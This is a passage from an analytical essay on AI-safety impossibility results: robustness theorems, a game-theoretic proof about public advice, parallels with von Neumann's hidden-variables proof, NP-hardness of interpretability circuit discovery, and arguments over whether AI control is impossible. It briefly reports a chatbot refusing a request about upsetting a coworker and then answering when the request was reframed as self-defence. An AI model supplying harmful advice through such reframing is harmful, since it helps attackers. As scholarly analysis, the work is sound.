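Perhaps no realistic image lies halfway between a 2 and a 7. Hornischer's main theorem doesn't depend on whether one does, because it replaces the assumption about paths with further principles. Let φ be a behaviour. Rob(φ) means that the model shows φ robustly on the current input, and Some(φ) means that it shows φ on at least one input.

| Principle | In words | Formula |
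|---|---|---|
| Factivity | If the model robustly shows a behaviour, it shows it | Rob(φ) → φ |
| Robustness | If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly | φ → Rob(φ) |
| Countermodels | If the model fails to show a trustworthy behaviour, then on some input it robustly fails to show it | ¬φ → Some(Rob(¬φ)) |
| Moore-closure | If φ is trustworthy, so is the behaviour of showing φ or robustly not showing it | φ ∨ Rob(¬φ) |

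Countermodels requires a clear negative case. If we can trust a model when it reads an image as a 7, there should be some image, perhaps a completely black one, that it would not read as a 7 even after small changes. The behaviour in Moore-closure amounts to being impossible to trick, meaning that either the model already reads the image as a 7 or no small change will make it do so. Hornischer thinks we could hardly trust a model's readings of 7 if we could not also trust it to resist such tricks.

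The proof adapts an argument about knowledge that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Fitch's lemma is that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known. Suppose that p is true but nobody knows it. Then "p, and nobody knows that p" is also true, so by hypothesis someone could know it. That person would know both p and that nobody knows p. But people can only know truths, so nobody would know p, which is a contradiction. According to *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026), Fitch and others observed that the reasoning works for any operator that, like knowledge, applies only to truths and applies to p and to q separately whenever it applies to "p and q". Robustness, as usually defined, has both features.

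Suppose that reading an image as a 7 is trustworthy, and that some image lies on the border, meaning the model does not read it as a 7 but does read a similar image as one. The model can therefore be tricked on this image. By Moore-closure, being impossible to trick is also a trustworthy behaviour, and the model fails to show it here. By Countermodels, there is then an image t on which the model *robustly* fails to show it, so t and every image similar to it lie on the border. Since t is on the border, the model reads some image u similar to t as a 7. But u is on the border too, so the model does not read it as a 7. This is a contradiction, so no image lies on the border.

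The conclusion, that a trustworthy behaviour never changes between similar inputs, is weaker than that of the first theorem. It is harmless if the realistic 2s and 7s form two clusters with a wide gap between them, because the model can then read everything in one cluster as a 2 and everything in the other as a 7. Other tasks have no such gap. For example, a bank that lends only to people above a certain income will treat applicants on either side of that cutoff differently, even if their incomes differ by only a dollar.

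### Three ways to define robustness

Hornischer considers three definitions of robustness and what we must give up under each. The *uniform* definition uses a fixed radius, as in the chain of eleven steps. If we also count every robust behaviour as trustworthy, all four principles hold, so trustworthy behaviour must be trivial. Hornischer concludes that the definition is too strong for all but the simplest tasks.

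The *non-uniform* definition requires only that each input have some radius, which may shrink as the input approaches the border. Trustworthy behaviour no longer has to be trivial under this definition. The Countermodels principle fails because a border has no thickness, so no image can be robustly on it. But the definition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a neural network gives each image a score and answers "stop sign" when the score is above 0.9. Network scores normally change continuously with the pixels, so an image with a score of 0.93 has neighbours that also score above 0.9. The network's "stop sign" answers are therefore all robust, even if it is untrained. The guaranteed radius may be smaller than a computer can represent, and requiring a minimum radius leads back to the uniform definition.

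The *probabilistic* definition counts a behaviour as robust on an input if the model shows it with high probability, say above 0.7, on a random nearby input. This violates Factivity, since a model may behave one way on most neighbours of an image and another way on the image itself. But Hornischer proves that the theorem needs only a weaker form of Factivity, which this definition satisfies under plausible conditions, so it must also violate another principle. In Hornischer's worked example, that principle is again Countermodels. A drawback specific to this definition is that a model could robustly show each of two behaviours without robustly showing both together, since each might have a probability of 0.75 while the probability of both together is only 0.5. Hornischer still considers the definition a promising compromise between the other two.

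### Five mechanisms of impossibility

Hornischer's theorem is an example of only one kind of impossibility result. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the results in their survey into five groups by mechanism, and trace all five mechanisms to a mismatch in size, such as having only finite data to pick out one of infinitely many models.

| Mechanism | Example | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Undecidability | Always answering, always being right, and covering every program |
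| Indistinguishability | Unobservable states of a system | Always identifying the state, and using only observations that several states share |
| Induction | "No free lunch" theorems about learning | Outperforming other learners on average, and treating all possible problems as equally likely |
| Trade-offs | Arrow's theorem about voting | The goals themselves |
| Intractability | Deep networks with no shallow equivalent of manageable size | Doing the job in every case, and staying within a budget |

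The last column, which goes beyond the survey, shows that a proved result of any of these kinds can be stated as a conflict between requirements, but the goals themselves conflict only in a trade-off. The other conflicts depend heavily on some restriction, such as using only certain observations. People who can lift the restriction, for example by looking inside the system, may not have to give up anything they wanted.

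Only five of the survey's 44 entries are trade-offs. Some entries are not conflicts at all, because nobody has proved them. One is Goodhart's law, the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim at it. Brcic and Yampolskiy list it under induction and mark it as unproved, so for now it must rest on experience or some broader theory.

### Advice that helps only defenders

A recent trade-off concerns chatbots that cannot tell whom they are helping. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said instead that they expected a coworker to do this to them, and asked what strategies to look out for, it supplied a list. Someone with bad intentions could ask the second question. But there might be advice that only the target can use, so the example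 does not show that every answer that helps the target must also help the bully.

Mattsson and colleagues model the situation as a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI advises them, and it has more computing power than either. They prove that three requirements conflict:

1. In every game, the advice enables the defender to work out their best strategy.
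2. In at least one game, the advice does not enable the attacker to work out theirs.
3. The advice is public, so both players receive it and can interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. If public advice reveals the defender's best strategy, the attacker can work out that strategy too. In all but a negligible share of games, the attacker can then find its own best strategy by solving linear equations.

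Suppose a guard can watch the north gate or the south gate, and a thief chooses one to enter. The loss is 2 if the thief enters an unwatched north gate, 1 if the thief enters an unwatched south gate, and 0 if the gate is watched. The guard does best by watching the north gate two thirds of the time, because the expected loss is then 2/3 whichever gate the thief chooses. A thief who learns this knows that the value of the game is 2/3. If the thief chooses the north gate with probability q, the expected loss is 1 − q when the guard watches north and 2q when the guard watches south. Setting both equal to 2/3 gives q = 1/3, which is the thief's best strategy.

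Anyone can solve a game this small without advice. In large games, finding a best strategy from scratch is probably much harder than solving linear equations, but this is a hardness assumption. The theorem holds without it, but if it is false, the attacker never needed the advice. If it is true and attackers need help with some games, any two of the requirements can hold together, because the AI could advise the defender in private, publish its advice, or say nothing.

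The conflict also depends on requiring full help in *every* game. Mattsson and colleagues describe a second model, in which the players lack information instead of computing power. One game has four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's move matters, and in the other two only the attacker's. If the AI announces everything it knows, each side wins half the time, as they would without any advice. If it speaks only when the defender's move matters, the defender wins three quarters of the time. So public advice can help the defender alone in some games, but not in others, such as when both players are looking for the same treasure.

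Developers can respond by giving up any one of the requirements. They can vet users, as some already do for their most capable models, or have the AI ask questions that a victim could answer more easily than an attacker, though attackers may learn to fake the answers. Developers can also make the advice less precise, but competition discourages them from making their products less useful.

### Von Neumann's proof and the choice of what to drop

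The main objection to relying on conflicts is that a contradiction shows that at least one requirement must be given up, but not which one. Nobody can build an AI that meets all three of Mattsson and colleagues' requirements, but that does not mean harmless advice is impossible. To call one property impossible for a class of systems, we need to know that everything else on the list holds for the whole class. People often assume this, and a famous proof in physics shows how serious the resulting mistake can be.

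Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists hoped that further facts, called hidden variables, fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann derived a contradiction from this idea and four assumptions. One of them, additivity, was that the average of a sum of two quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure both at once.

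The spin of an electron illustrates the conflict. In suitable units, measuring the spin along one direction gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it at right angles to that direction, but nobody can make both measurements at once. Quantum mechanics also has a quantity that corresponds to the sum of these two. Measuring it requires a separate measurement, along the diagonal, which always gives +√2 or −√2 (about ±1.41). If hidden variables fix every result in advance, each quantity has a single value for a given setting of the variables, and its average is that value. Additivity would then require ±1.41 to be the sum of two numbers that are each +1 or −1, but such a sum can only be −2, 0 or 2.

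Three years later the philosopher Grete Hermann objected to the additivity assumption, and the physicist John Bell independently made the same objection in 1966. Experiments support additivity for averages over many electrons, and hidden variables are consistent with that. Suppose the first measurement always gives +1 and the second gives +1 and −1 equally often, so their averages are 1 and 0. Quantum mechanics predicts that the diagonal measurement will give +1.41 about 85% of the time and −1.41 otherwise, for an average of 1. The averages add up, but the values for a single electron never do. Hermann wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption", in the translation that Mermin and Schack (2018) quote in *Homer nodded*. In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, Bell (1966) called the essential axioms of such proofs "unreasonable".

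In 1952, David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory, a counterexample to von Neumann's proof. Dardashti quotes two physicists who still called the proof a "rather decisive answer" in 1963.

Scholars disagree about what von Neumann thought he had proved. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, defends the proof as valid and argues that von Neumann never claimed to exclude all hidden variables. On this reading, he meant to show that any hidden-variable theory must abandon the quantum way of representing physical quantities. Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann attributed the conflict with hidden variables to his assumptions about representation and overlooked the additivity assumption. Both sides accept that the conflict exists, but more than eighty years after the proof they were still arguing about which assumption is responsible.

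The principle Countermodels in Hornischer's theorem may be a counterpart to von Neumann's additivity rule, although Hornischer does not make the comparison. Von Neumann took a rule that is obvious for quantities that people can measure together and extended it to quantities that they cannot. Countermodels is plausible for a behaviour like reading an image as a 7, since a black image is a clear negative case. But the proof applies it to the behaviour of being impossible to trick, where a clear negative case would be an image surrounded entirely by border. The principle may seem plausible because of the simple cases. Someone who concluded from the theorem that trustworthy AI is impossible would give up the goal when they might only need to revise one principle.

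### From no-go theorems to design rules

According to Dardashti, people often give up the goal because it is the one element that nobody has established yet, while the others look like accepted science. A series of theorems can reinforce this mistake. Before Coleman and Mandula's 1967 proof about combining symmetries, two other physicists had proved similar results in 1964 and 1965, and each new proof removed restrictions that the previous one had needed. The series looked like mounting evidence that the goal was impossible, even though all three proofs used Lie algebras, the structure that supersymmetry later replaced.

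Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best understood at first as "go theorems", which show researchers where to look for a way forward. If researchers revise an assumption and run into a new contradiction or an absurd result, they have more reason to keep that assumption, and the case for impossibility gets stronger. Bell, for example, rejected von Neumann's version of additivity, proved a new theorem that required additivity only for quantities that can be measured together, and then questioned an assumption of that theorem too.

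This is good advice for AI, but Dardashti's examples are mostly theorems that physicists found ways around, so we can't infer from them how often that happens. Also, the physicists who found supersymmetry gave up a mathematical assumption that few people valued for its own sake, whereas resolving a conflict between safety requirements often means giving up something people want, such as the privacy of users who have to prove who they are.

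A theorem's force also depends on what it is used for. Bell's 1964 theorem is about theories in which influences travel only locally. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, points out that such results lose their force as no-go theorems when the question is what kinds of machines people could build to reproduce the statistics of quantum mechanics. Similarly, a proof that no classifier is perfectly robust matters much more to someone who wants a guarantee than to someone who would accept a low failure rate.

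Guo's doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proposes to turn impossibility results into engineering rules. Guo calls such a result a design specification if designers can compute the limit from observable features of the system, and can use the theorem to determine how much performance they lose by crossing it and what to do instead. Guo's main example is a limit on how many steps of reasoning a transformer can carry out reliably. Guo estimates it at 19 to 31 steps for twelve designs, and recommends handing longer problems to external tools.

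Guo gives the example of an assistant that answers questions about financial regulation in twelve steps, which is within the limit even for old models such as GPT-2 Medium. If each step has a 3% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. Guo therefore adds a second check, which would reduce the error rate to 3.2% if errors were independent, as the theory assumes. They were not, so the measured rate was 4.7%. Like an impossibility claim, a design rule depends on the premise that it applies to the system, but engineers find out sooner when that premise is false.

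The public-advice theorem does not yet meet Guo's conditions. It suggests what developers could do, but Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not establish how much harm developers would avoid by making the advice slightly less helpful. Hornischer's theorem has the same gap, since it does not show how many inputs lie near a border. Proving that requirements conflict can therefore give developers little help in deciding how much of each to give up.

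### Do the requirements assume an essence?

Someone who thinks that modal knowledge depends on knowing essences could object that the conflict view relies on essences too. We presumably accept that trustworthy behaviour must be robust because this is part of what it is to be trustworthy. If so, Hornischer's theorem starts from a claim about the essence of trustworthiness, and without that claim we can't draw any conclusions about trust from the theorem.

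Hornischer's case for the principle gives this objection some support, because it is an argument about what knowledge and trustworthiness are. It compares trustworthy behaviour with knowledge. Suppose you look at a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago. You form a true belief about the time, but you don't know the time, because you would have been wrong if you had looked a minute earlier. Many philosophers conclude that knowledge also requires being right in similar cases. Hornischer suggests that a model that reads a stop sign correctly, but would misread it if it had a sticker on it, is like the person looking at the clock.

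The theorem does not depend on that argument. If we replace "trustworthy" with "approved by the inspector", the proof still holds for any inspector whose standards satisfy the four principles. People can adopt a standard without a theory of what it fundamentally is. For example, experts appointed by the European Commission count an AI system as trustworthy only if it obeys the law, is ethical and is robust. Regulators who demanded robustness together with the other three principles would face Hornischer's conflict even if they were wrong about the nature of trust.

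Hornischer also applies the same formulas to other subjects, including explainability. If Rob(φ) means that we can explain why a model shows a behaviour, the same conflict arises, and Hornischer again suggests giving up Countermodels. There would then be a behaviour that we can explain whenever it occurs but whose absence we can never explain. The same proof works for both robustness and explainability, so it cannot depend on anything specific to either.

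The question of essence comes back when people choose which requirement to drop. Someone may refuse to drop robustness, insisting that a system without it would not *really* be trustworthy. They would need an argument about what trust is, or about what people want when they ask for it. That argument is about a human standard, so people can have it without knowing what AI systems essentially are. They do need to know whether the theorem's assumptions hold for the systems, for example whether a chatbot has any way of telling a defender from an attacker. They can find out by examining the chatbot and how its developer has deployed it.

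## The view that background theory justifies the claim

People can apply a proof of conflict only if they have reason to accept its assumptions. They can check some assumptions by examining a system, but others belong to a general theory. An engineer who says that a wooden footbridge cannot carry a tank relies on a theory of how much load wood can bear, and the claim is only as well justified as that theory. Some philosophers think many modal claims are justified this way. In AI safety, the clearest examples are proofs that certain ways of interpreting neural networks are too hard for any computer. These proofs depend on an unproven assumption about computation.

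### Williamson's test

Timothy Williamson counts a supposition as impossible if developing it leads to a contradiction. Let A □→ B mean "if A were true, B would be true", let ◇A mean "possibly A", and let ⊥ be a contradiction. The test relies on two equivalences:

□A ↔ (¬A □→ ⊥)

◇A ↔ ¬(A □→ ⊥)

A proposition is impossible exactly when a contradiction would follow if it were true. *Counterfactuals, Modal Knowledge, and Understanding* (Rusu, 2025) quotes Williamson's further condition that the supposition must "robustly" yield the contradiction, presumably so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary way of filling in the details.

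People already reason like this when they make choices or learn from experience, and scientists do it when they work out what would happen if a hypothesis were true. If Williamson is right, nobody needs a special faculty for detecting necessities.

Williamson's examples are rocks and gold, but the test can also be tried on AI. Suppose one person approves each action of an AI agent separately, and the agent takes a thousand actions a second. The person then has a thousandth of a second for each approval. If we hold fixed that people need at least a tenth of a second to react to anything, we get a contradiction, so this kind of oversight is impossible. We wouldn't get the contradiction without holding that reaction time fixed.

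### What to hold fixed

Williamson gives no rule for recognising the "constitutive" facts that he wants thinkers to hold fixed. Mallozzi reports that the philosopher Tuomas Tahko asks whether a thinker should hold fixed gold's atomic number or the electric charge of its nucleus. Laws of nature raise a bigger difficulty. Williamson lets thinkers rely on their sense of how nature works. If they therefore hold every law fixed, every law counts as necessary, although most philosophers think the laws could have been different. If they hold only some fixed, they need a way to choose which.

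Paul Boghossian objected that people would have to know the constitutive truths before they could use the test. Williamson replied that he had never meant to reduce modal knowledge to some other kind. Rusu accepts this reply but worries that people who hold different facts fixed end up with different notions of necessity, and experts do disagree about what to hold fixed. Similarly, in AI, a chip designer may hold fixed the speed of today's hardware, while a mathematician holds fixed only mathematics. Both can be right when the designer calls a computation impossible and the mathematician calls it possible.

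One way to avoid this problem is to ask people to name the theory they are relying on, instead of looking for a single correct list of facts.

### Theories instead of essences

The philosopher Bob Fischer requires this for "extraordinary" modal claims, those far from everyday life. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a person is justified in believing such a claim only if they are justified in believing a theory from which it follows. For example, someone who thinks that minds could exist without bodies needs a theory that implies this. The theory may be about essences, but it doesn't have to be. Fischer would have people choose between theories by weighing virtues such as simplicity.

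A claim about every AI system that anyone could build is surely extraordinary in this sense. By Fischer's standard, someone who finds it hard to imagine controlling a superintelligence isn't justified in calling control impossible until they have a theory that implies that it is.

The encyclopedia's objection is that modal judgements sometimes come before the theory. George Berkeley could not conceive of a tree existing without anyone perceiving it, and used this as a reason to believe that existence depends on perception. Fischer's account seems to require Berkeley to justify the theory first.

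Bueno and Shalkowski (2015), in *Modalism and Theoretical Virtues*, defend modalism, the view that possibility and necessity are basic and cannot be defined in other terms. They first assume that inconsistent claims cannot all be true, which people can accept whether or not they believe in essences. The rest of their account relies on ordinary knowledge. People who understand wood could know that a wooden table would break under a 26,000-pound elephant, even if nobody had ever made a table. Similarly, a runner with a broken foot can know that they won't finish a marathon in under three hours, because that would take a pace of less than seven minutes a mile and they know how long it takes them to hobble to the postbox.

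Bueno and Shalkowski think that we can have this knowledge without a theory of essences. Philosophers disagree about whether reality is modal at the deepest level, but none thinks that tables would be indestructible if it were not. A critic can reply that knowing that wood is breakable is already modal knowledge, so the account does not explain how we first get such knowledge. This gap is serious for a complete theory of modal knowledge, but it matters less to someone who already accepts a background theory and wants to know what it rules out.

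Bueno and Shalkowski disagree with Fischer about simplicity. They argue that a theory's simplicity is a reason to believe it only if we already know that the world is simple in the relevant way. For example, a cook who wants to show that somebody ate breakfast in the kitchen will point to the crumbs and eggshells rather than to the elegance of that explanation.

One of their examples comes from mathematics. To well-order a set is to arrange its members so that every non-empty part of it has a first member. Mathematicians can prove that every set has such an ordering if they assume the axiom of choice, a principle about selecting one member from each of many sets. Let AC be the axiom and WO the claim about ordering. Those who accept the axiom as necessary can reason as follows:

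1. □(AC → WO)
2. □AC
3. So, □WO

A mathematician who doubts an axiom can accept that it implies a theorem and still reject the theorem. Many impossibility results in computer science similarly depend on an unproved claim about computation.

### P, NP and NP-hardness

The best-known claim of this kind is P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but filling one in may take a long search. Every problem in P is also in NP, and P ≠ NP means that some problems in NP are not in P. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete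 if it is also in NP. So no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method if P ≠ NP, while every NP-complete problem has one if P = NP.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Many interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by finding a *circuit*, a small part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of neurons arranged in successive layers. Every standard transformer contains multi-layer perceptrons.

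One problem that Adolfi and colleagues study is finding, for a given input, a circuit of at most a certain size that produces the network's output with all other neurons removed. Checking a proposed circuit takes only one run. But a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no algorithm solves it in polynomial time for every network.

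They obtain similar results for many other things that researchers look for:

| What the researcher wants | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the behaviour by itself | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the behaviour | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons that carry the behaviour over from one input to others | NP-complete | NP-hard |
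| To know whether the behaviour survives the loss of any few neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| The number of circuits that reproduce the behaviour | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| A circuit that reproduces the behaviour, with one neuron that it cannot lose | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs but not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

For coNP problems, "no" answers are quick to check, and #P problems involve counting solutions. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones. The extra difficulty here is that a proposed circuit must match the network on every possible input, so even checking it is hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a researcher's test inputs but not on others.

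The search for a small circuit remains intractable even if the network has few layers, or if the researcher accepts a circuit that is larger than the smallest one by some fixed number of neurons. Other compromises help. For example, if a researcher wants to know whether a behaviour depends on a particular set of ten neurons, there are only 1,024 combinations to try removing, however large the network is.

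The polynomial-time method for finding a circuit with one indispensable neuron is a binary search. It puts the neurons in any order and switches off the first half. If the behaviour survives, it switches off half of the remaining neurons too. If not, it switches half of the neurons it just switched off back on. It repeats this until it finds a neuron in the order where the behaviour survives with all the earlier neurons off, but not when that neuron is switched off too. That neuron and all the later ones form the circuit, and the circuit cannot lose that neuron. For a network of a million neurons, this takes about 20 tests, provided that switching everything off would change the behaviour.

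This circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful, and it is hard to be sure that none are superfluous. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show this in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with a toy network. Component v₁ gives the right answer by itself, while v₂ and v₃ produce identical signals that cancel each other out. In a circuit made of all three, removing any single component changes the answer, so each looks essential. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which still gives the right answer.

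### What worst-case hardness leaves open

NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method fails on some networks, but those networks could be rare or unlike any that people train.

The training of neural networks is a useful comparison. As *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts, Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only two hidden units and one output unit can classify a given set of examples perfectly. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of parameters. This is consistent with the theorem, because they use different and much larger networks and don't require a perfect fit. It would have been wrong to conclude from the theorem that training neural networks was hopeless.

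Circuit discovery has also had some practical success. *MechRL* (2026) describes a system that learned to find circuits for twelve behaviours and then found circuits for new behaviours without a separate search for each. Hadad and colleagues use software for verifying neural networks to find image-classifier circuits that provably match the full model across whole regions of inputs. These results are consistent with the hardness proofs, since neither method finds the smallest circuit in every network.

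A system's structure can also make a hard question easy. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks when an engineer can remove an input from a system without changing any of its decisions. Checking even one removal is coNP-complete in general, but Simas answers the question completely for a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier's input has 16 blocks with four possible values each, or more than four billion combinations. Because the classifier is a decision tree, Simas could compare its branches instead of running every combination. Keeping every decision the same requires 15 of the 16 blocks, although 11 are enough for the 510 images in the test set.

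There is also evidence that finding circuits is hard in practice. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits one method identifies in transformers change markedly when the prompts are paraphrased. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes good circuits easy to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. For the NP-complete problems, they suggest translating the problems into logical formulas and using existing solvers, which often work well in practice even though the worst case is hard.

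### How well supported the assumption is

Adolfi and colleagues write that NP-hard problems "cannot be computed by polynomial-time algorithms". Computer scientists often leave "if P ≠ NP" unsaid like this, and the condition can then be lost when others cite the result. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, cites Adolfi and colleagues when it calls circuit discovery "computationally intractable in its naive form". Simas includes "unless P = NP" when stating one result, which makes it easier for readers to see the assumption they are accepting.

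Adolfi and colleagues proved that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method finds these circuits in every network. Claiming outright that no such method exists therefore requires a reason to believe that P ≠ NP. For an NP-complete problem, the converse also holds, because P = NP would mean that the problem has a polynomial-time method. The impossibility claim is then true exactly when P ≠ NP, so any other argument for it would also support P ≠ NP, and the two claims are equally well supported.

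The same holds for the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem in the table, because P = NP would make it tractable. Counting circuits might remain hard even if P = NP. The result about networks with few layers needs a stronger assumption, FPT ≠ W[1], which nobody has derived from P ≠ NP. So the impossibility claims that people draw from this paper do not all have the same support.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. Two complexity theorists differ on its prospects. Scott Aaronson expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, while Lance Fortnow sees no good approach.

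Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it. A proof would make the results that assume only P ≠ NP unconditional, but it would not show that the hard networks are ones that people actually train.

### When theories conflict or turn out to be false

One objection is that theories conflict and many have turned out to be false. Newton's mechanics sets no maximum speed, so a physicist relying on it in 1890 could reasonably have thought that a signal might travel from Earth to Mars in under a second. Einstein's theory of relativity rules this out. If a claim about what is possible can change when physicists change their minds, perhaps it was never knowledge of what is possible.

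Defenders of this view reply that people justify claims of physical impossibility in the same way, since scientists learn the laws of nature by building and testing theories. An engineer who says that nobody on Earth can halt an AI agent on Mars within a second is relying on relativity. The engineer could be wrong, but few people would call the claim unjustified for that reason. Anyone who demands certainty before calling something impossible would have to give up this claim too.

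A claim can also be true even if the theory used to support it is false. In 1824 Sadi Carnot argued that there is a limit to the efficiency of heat engines, and his argument treated heat as an indestructible fluid. There is no such fluid, but later physicists derived the same limit from the second law of thermodynamics. Until then, people who knew the fluid theory was false needed another reason to believe in the limit.

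When good theories conflict, Bueno and Shalkowski recommend agnosticism in proportion to how contentious the assumptions are. They apply this to the claim that gold necessarily has atomic number 79, because that claim depends on a disputed theory of essences. P ≠ NP is much less contentious among experts, even though AI overturned some long-held mathematical expectations in 2026.

One weakness in the comparison with physics is that relativity made precise predictions that experiments could have refuted but didn't, while nobody can test P ≠ NP by measurement. Much of the case for P ≠ NP is that computer scientists have searched for more than fifty years without finding a polynomial-time algorithm for any of the thousands of known NP-complete problems. How far this supports the claims about circuits depends on how strongly a failed search counts as evidence that no such algorithm exists.

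## The view that experience and failed attempts justify the claim

The failed search behind the belief that P ≠ NP is one kind of experience, and people often rely on experience to judge what things can do. A cook knows that a glass dish can shatter because other glass dishes have shattered. It is less clear whether experience can justify a claim of impossibility, such as the claim that nobody can control highly capable AI systems.

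### What similar things have done

Roca-Royes (2023), in *Inductive Knowability of the Modal*, defends the view that people learn what a thing can do from what relevantly similar things have done. Suppose a wooden table in an office has never broken. Its owner can still work out that it could:

1. Another wooden table broke.
2. Whatever happens is possible, so it was possible for that table to break.
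3. Nature is uniform, so every wooden table can break.
4. The office table is wooden, so it can break.

The inference is only as strong as the similarity between the cases. Roca-Royes calls a shared feature an "epistemic anchor" if it makes the step to other cases safe. For example, being wooden is an anchor for being breakable. Some animals are naturally purple, but being an animal is not an anchor for being naturally purple, because those animals are too unlike cows to be evidence of whether a cow could be purple. On this account, our present evidence doesn't settle whether purple cows are possible. The example comes from the modal sceptic Peter van Inwagen.

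Roca-Royes does not discuss AI, but the account is easy to apply to it. If engineers have fully verified one small image classifier, they have reason to think they can verify another of the same size and design. If testers have tricked one chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, they can expect to trick similar chatbots. Neither case is much evidence about a superintelligence, because nobody knows which features of today's systems are anchors for what people could do with it.

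The account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as possibility-first, supports possibility claims much more readily than impossibility claims. For example, one broken table is enough to show that tables can break. Seeing a million cows that are all brown shows that cows can be brown, but not that they can't be another color.

In 2017 Roca-Royes thought the method's design prevented it from ever delivering knowledge of impossibilities, but withdrew this claim in the 2023 paper. The method needs only an established fact about what is possible, necessary or impossible for one thing, which it then extends to similar things. Roca-Royes imagines a world where people live several times and remember their earlier lives. If each person came from the same egg and sperm every time, they would have evidence that nobody could have come from different ones. People in our world have no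 such evidence and cannot create it, so Roca-Royes concedes that the method can never give us knowledge of some impossibilities. If anyone does know them, philosophers will have to explain how in some other way.

Roca-Royes defends other limits of the method as a virtue because they show that its conclusions depend on what the world is like. If most species of furry mammal had purple members, a person who had only seen brown cows could reasonably conclude that a cow could be purple. People can also reduce these limits by making new things happen. If a company built a controllable superintelligence, that would show that one is possible, but nothing a company could build would show that one is impossible.

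Once someone has established an impossibility by other means, experience can still extend it to similar systems. Suppose a researcher runs a network of ten neurons on one input and tests all 1,024 sets of neurons. If no set of fewer than six neurons reproduces the output, a circuit that small is impossible for that network and input. On Roca-Royes's revised account, the researcher might then expect the same of other networks with the same design and training.

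### Years of work and no agreed path

Unlike the search in the ten-neuron network, most searches do not cover every candidate. One argument that advanced AI is uncontrollable relies on the "outside view", which means judging a project by its track record instead of its technical details. After years of work, researchers do not agree on what the problem of controlling AI is or how hard it is, and they have no clear path to a solution. Studying one problem also tends to uncover others. Proponents accept that this does not prove that control is impossible rather than merely hard, but they conclude that nobody should dismiss the possibility.

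That conclusion is reasonable, but the same kind of record has preceded both success and failure. For centuries inventors failed to build either flying machines or perpetual motion machines. The Paris Academy of Sciences was right to stop examining designs for perpetual motion in 1775, decades before physicists formulated the law of conservation of energy, but someone who gave up on flight that year because of a similar record would have been wrong.

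Discovering new problems is not much evidence either way, since successful projects also run into them. The Wright brothers found that twisting a glider's wings to make it turn could swing its nose in the wrong direction, and they solved this by adding a rudder. New problems would be stronger evidence of impossibility if they all came from one source that nobody could remove.

Supporters of the outside view often add that AI companies have put far more effort into making systems capable than into making them safe. This may be a good reason to spend more on safety, but it weakens their argument, because finding nothing is less surprising when people have searched less.

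### How much a failed search shows

Probability theory makes this precise. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the goal is impossible. Let s be the chance that the search would have succeeded if a solution existed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the goal is impossible after the search has failed is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s)).

Suppose the odds are even at first and s is 30%. Imagine 200 problems, of which 100 have a solution. The searchers solve 30 of those and fail on the other 70, as well as on the 100 that have no solution. Of these 170 failures, 100 are on impossible problems, so a failure raises the probability of impossibility from 50% to about 59%.

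Changing the quality of the search changes the result a great deal:

| Chance that the search would have found a solution if there was one | Probability of impossibility after it fails, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 51% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 60% | 71% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

The updated probability also depends on the starting one. Someone who gave impossibility a probability of 10% should raise it to about 14% after a failed search that had a 30% chance of succeeding if the property were possible.

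Many failures can add up to strong evidence of impossibility, but only if they are independent. If ten teams each have an independent 30% chance of finding a solution that exists, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Their failure would raise the probability that no solution exists from 50% to about 97%. If all ten rely on the same approach and succeed or fail together, their failure provides no more evidence than one team's, and the probability is only 59%. The physicists who tried to combine symmetries in the 1960s were closer to the second case, because they all used Lie algebras.

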